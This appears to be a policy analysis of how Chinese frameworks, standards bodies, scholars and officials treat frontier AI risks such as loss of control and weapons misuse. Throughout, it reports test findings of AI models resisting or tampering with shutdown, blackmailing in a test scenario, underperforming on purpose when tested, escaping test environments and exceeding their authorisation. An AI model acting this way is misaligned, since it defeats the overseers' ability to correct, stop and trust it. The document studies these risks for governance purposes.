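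The guidance leaves out loss of control on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable, because in Concordia's own assessment DeepSeek's model resisted shutdown less often with guardrails, which people who download the model can leave off. One such result doesn't prove that open release increases the risk, but it is a reason to study the question before excluding the risk.

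### Scholars' words for the same dangers

The term "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能) appeared in the Chinese press well before the framework. In July 2024 the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2024) wrote that the potential and safety risks of frontier AI were becoming clearer, and called for cooperation against "extreme risks". The report then discussed data security and privacy, with comments from Guo Yike, provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Concordia's category excludes data security, so the newspaper was using the term more broadly than Concordia does.

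The English phrase has spread beyond Concordia and its partners. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a framework for "frontier risk evaluation" in *ForesightSafety Bench*. They work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among other places, and none lists an affiliation with Concordia or Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a discussion that CnAISDA held in July 2026.

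Other scholars describe severe dangers in the language of Chinese security policy. A common expression is "bottom-line thinking", meaning planning for the worst case and deciding in advance what must never happen. Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), starts from this idea and warns of a "Chernobyl accident" in AI. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, criticizes existing research for concentrating on how accidents unfold and what they cause while neglecting who is responsible and what later generations will inherit.

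Weng's remedies include safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems, which would fit easily into the Shanghai framework. But he also wants to stop AI from passing on energy consumption, "ethical debt" and social breakdown to later generations, most of which is outside frontier AI risk. Classifying the paper under that heading would reflect his concern with catastrophe but misdescribe his subject.

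Vocabulary also varies within one institution. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary for the website of the CAC, the internet regulator, on an official AI safety framework. According to China Daily, he described the framework's aim as guarding the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. His colleagues use the term "frontier risks" for much the same dangers in their English-language technical reports. The choice of words may depend on the audience as much as on the author's beliefs.

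Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, distinguishes "future AI risks" from safety problems in today's applications, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. A Fudan University team led by the philosopher Yang Qingfeng framed the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's report *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026) around "ASI", or artificial superintelligence.

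"Red lines" is the key term in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings led since 2023 by prominent computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada. At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants warned of growing evidence that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. Their statement calls for safety assurances from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that countries can verify. These red lines concern how AI systems behave, whereas those in the Shanghai framework are outcomes. A model that copied itself to another computer but did no damage there could therefore cross the first kind without crossing the second.

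The signatories included Fu Ying, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory also signed. The shared talk of red lines therefore comes partly from one network and shouldn't count as several independent endorsements.

### Warnings about loss of control

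Some experts close to the state warn specifically of loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports such a warning from an expert at a leading national security think tank.

Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, told the World AI Conference that AI was beginning to improve itself. He argued that once AI ran its own training, it would develop faster and could go beyond what people can predict or control. If he is right, progress could look slow until shortly before it becomes very fast, so a slow start would be a poor reason to wait.

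How urgent loss of control seems depends on how officials set priorities. If they rank dangers by likelihood over the next few years, it may well come below fraud or cyberattacks. Bottom-line thinking, which starts from the worst outcome, would justify some preparation even if the chance were small. The choice of approach matters less for misuse, which is already a practical concern. Z.ai, for example, delayed GLM-5.3 because of abilities the model already had.

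## Frontier risks in Chinese government frameworks, standards and tests

At least one Chinese state body, CAICT, ranks dangers by likelihood. In a November 2025 report, it gave loss of control from artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. The standards committee TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and remedies, every September since 2024, and each edition lists loss of control.

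The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is a benchmark regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. The framework is therefore better evidence of what officials and their advisers worry about than of what companies do.

### Three editions of TC260's framework

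| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Loss of control | Application, under "ethical risks" | Derivative | Derivative, with related behaviour in the other two classes |
| Weapons misuse | Application: nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, missiles | Application: knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Application, for example autonomous cyber weapons |
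| Countermeasures include | Filtering training data, limiting services, tracing end use | Filtering training data, human control at critical stages, circuit breakers | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response, regulatory sandboxes |
| "Frontier" as a class | No | No | No |

Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, application risks from the way people use it, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society.

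TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) classes weapons misuse as one of the "real-world risks". TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and could help people design cyber weapons. Loss of control is the last risk the framework lists, right after changing views on employment, fertility and education. TC260 describes an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans.

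TC260's advice on weapons was much more practical than its advice on loss of control. It tells developers to keep sensitive material about weapons out of training data, remove features that people might abuse, and get better at tracing what customers use a system for. Its measures for ethical risks deal mostly with discrimination, but also include emergency controls for AI in government and critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, TC260 asks users in these fields to keep AI under human control and be ready to switch to human methods after an accident. These precautions would help a power company whose AI had failed, but would not help much if a system had already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

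No edition treats frontier AI as a separate class, but TC260 came close in 2024, when it proposed registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, without giving a figure. Such a register could include a highly capable model even if few people used it, whereas registration currently depends on a service's influence on public opinion.

Edition 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework added a third class of risk, derivative risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists access to weapons knowledge as an application risk and self-aware AI beyond human control as a derivative risk. It also attributes all three classes to edition 1.0, but the text of that edition has only two.

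Sheehan and Singer found edition 2.0 more detailed on both dangers. TC260 now warned that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. It again proposed, among other remedies, keeping sensitive material out of the training data, but that does little to prevent a model from retrieving such material from other sources.

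On loss of control, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it began to acquire resources and copy itself, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It also proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These work only if the model doesn't tamper with the switch. DeepSeek's model sometimes did in Concordia's tests, so developers would have to put the switch where the model can't access it.

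The phrase "loss of control" has several meanings in these documents. In edition 1.0 it can also mean an ordinary malfunction, for instance in a self-driving car after an attack. In edition 2.0 it can mean that weapons knowledge spreads to people who shouldn't have it, which Concordia would class as misuse. Counting uses of the phrase would therefore overstate official concern about AI that escapes human direction.

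### What changed in edition 3.0

TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the drafters, who included one of its technical centres, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released").

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it speeds up its own development. It calls for vigilance about whether the pace and direction of this development will go beyond what people can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning gave a similar warning in 2025. The framework also calls for research on shared norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" from AI.

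TC260 still classifies AI that escapes human control as a derivative risk, but it now lists several related behaviours among the inherent risks of models: taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. A text box cites industry reports of models that altered shutdown scripts, did worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. Its application risks now include agents that launch cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

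In 2024, TC260 described loss of control as a future risk in which a self-aware machine might try to seize power. By 2026, part of what counted as loss of control was a defect that testers had already seen. This change matters in practice because a tester can easily check whether a model edits its shutdown script, whereas nobody knows how to test whether a model will try to seize power in the future.

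The principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" dates from edition 2.0. Edition 3.0's version specifically mentions agents and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The appendix on agents is also by far the longest of the three. On misuse, TC260 warns that attackers can now run complex cyberattacks with plain-language instructions, and could build and spread autonomous cyber weapons.

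Both recent editions grade risks by a system's level of intelligence, what it is used for and the scale of that use. A powerful model that a company kept for its own research might get a low grade for scale, even though its ability to break out of a test environment does not depend on how many customers it has.

### From the framework to standards

TC260 can move from guidance to drafting standards fairly quickly. It published a draft plan for standards four months after edition 1.0, and ten days after edition 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks.

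In March 2026 it set up a working group for AI safety, which had previously shared a group with quantum computing and other new technologies. The chair is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a police research institute and a state body that evaluates information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China. His laboratory wrote the framework of red lines with Concordia, so an advocate of the category now leads the group that drafts national AI safety standards.

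The priorities TC260 published in April are more conventional. They cover risk grading, companies' security maturity, humanlike chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data and personal information. Work on agents and guardrails could well address frontier risks, but none of the six items mentions weapons or loss of control.

Emergency-response guidelines came out in September 2025, a year after TC260 called for emergency plans and drills in edition 1.0 of its framework. They are most useful after something has gone wrong and can't replace testing before release.

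Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, identifies three gaps in testing in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What edition 3.0 focuses on"), a report on the state radio broadcaster's website. He says regulators lack routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. His remarks, as CNR reports them, don't mention tests for weapons knowledge or resistance to shutdown. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This would clearly improve on self-assessment alone, provided the tests cover the right dangers.

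### How CAICT uses "frontier"

In its November 2025 report, CAICT applied the word "frontier" to risks such as AI self-awareness and "alignment resistance", a model's resistance to training meant to correct its behaviour. CAICT seems to use the word in a sense closer to "newly emerging". A chatbot that seemed self-aware but did nothing dangerous could be a frontier risk for CAICT but not for Concordia, whose central cases include a model that explains how to make a pathogen when asked.

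Two months later, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("AI safety governance research report") used Concordia's exact phrase, 前沿人工智能风险. The phrase appears in a passage on tests for dangerous capabilities, where all the examples are foreign: the Frontier Model Forum, METR and the American companies that work with them. The report separately describes, under content security, the Chinese benchmark that CAICT helps to run.

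The evidence in that report is split the same way. On shutdown resistance, CAICT cites the American group Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. On deception, it cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of one test scenario. The figures from CAICT's own laboratory are for hallucination (false output presented as fact), with rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or sound.

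CAICT also concedes that companies can hardly calculate the probability that someone will use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. This weakens the case for ranking dangers by likelihood, because giving a disaster low priority is mostly a guess if nobody can estimate its probability.

### CAICT's own tests

CAICT launched the AI Safety Benchmark with the AI Industry Alliance of China in 2024. It included items on AI "consciousness", but mainly covered content security, resistance to attack and safety in applications. The results published in 2025 covered only hallucination and the security of coding models.

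CAICT released version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. It added tests for agents, for sectors such as energy and finance, and for frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. All the frontier items except self-awareness fit Concordia's category well. Version 2.0 is probably the clearest case of a Chinese state body adopting the category for its own testing.

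But the first results for 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia noted in the spring that the tests CAICT had announced for the first half of the year left out part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when the full frontier results would appear. CAICT has also tended to publish results without naming the models. Anonymous results can show that a problem is common, but customers can't use them to avoid the worst model, and they don't put pressure on its developer.

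In October 2026, Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* ("A warning about AI overstepping its bounds") that CAICT had tried to reproduce recent incidents. Under specific test conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems.

Hu gives no number of models and no rate, so the finding shows that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Hu makes much the same point, and adds that some evaluations switch off the safeguards that ordinary users get. Hu recommends cutting the internet connection rather than relying on an instruction not to use it, and requiring human confirmation before an agent touches money, important data or production equipment. Hu also calls for independent tests before highly autonomous models are released, and for new tests whenever a developer gives a model more tools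 or permissions.

### What officials said in 2026

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The statement carries more political weight than anything TC260 could publish, but it does not specify any tests or limits.

The CAC was more specific about agents. Several agencies had already warned about leaked data, malicious plugins and misunderstood instructions with OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China early in the year. In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines in which they asked developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and said that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. The term would cover an agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that evades its operators, so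 most of the work done under it may concern reliability.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The warning is about severe misuse, which is in substance a frontier AI risk. But it is mainly an argument for stronger defences and gives Chinese laboratories little reason to hold back their own models. Chinese models raise similar problems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute a month before Chen's warning.

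### The dispute over convergence

Matt Sheehan thinks the official meaning of AI safety is widening to include catastrophic risks, while the China Media Project stresses that political control remains central.

The three editions of the framework are good evidence for Sheehan's view. In 2024, loss of control was covered in one sentence at the end of the list of risks. By 2026, it appeared in the preface, the principles and all three classes of risk. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer of edition 2.0, considered the attention to existential risk one of that edition's most important updates.

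Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main audience for edition 2.0 was domestic, although TC260 publishes an English translation of each edition, which could suggest that such language is meant for foreigners. The first edition had already led to Chinese standards, and TC260 released edition 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, although the United Nations General Assembly met a week later.

The China Media Project's strongest evidence is what the state enforces. The binding rules on generative AI begin with the "Core Socialist Values", and the framework's first standards cover labelling of AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer themselves call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules and don't expect that to change.

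The framework also offers some support for this view. In edition 1.0, TC260 names "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content threatens. In edition 3.0, it describes attacks that get past a model's guardrails as a way to make the model output "illegal information". Concordia worries mainly that the same attacks could extract help with a weapon. A developer could meet TC260's concern by blocking banned political content and still leave the model able to help someone make a nerve agent.

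Sheehan is more convincing about what officials and their advisers discuss, and the China Media Project is more convincing about what companies must do. Political control and fear of runaway AI also conflict less than the dispute suggests. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. A government preoccupied with control therefore has its own reason to take the danger seriously, though not necessarily to publish test results or let other countries verify its limits.

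### What binding rules would add

Developers can currently ignore TC260's framework without breaking the law. Binding rules could require them to test a model for specified dangers before release, have a third party check the results and delay its release if it failed. The rules would also need to set a threshold for unacceptable risk, because the framework's advice to match safeguards to risk leaves developers to judge how much risk is too much.

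Such rules would also have to apply during development. The models described in TC260's text box broke into outside systems during testing, and the 2023 measures cover only services open to the public. Hu's article calls for clear responsibility for high-risk training and testing, which would begin to close this gap.

Legal scholars have proposed some of these duties. A model AI law from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require developers to monitor and assess the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law have called for technical safety standards, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

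Neither proposal is government policy. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. A draft law is still some way off.
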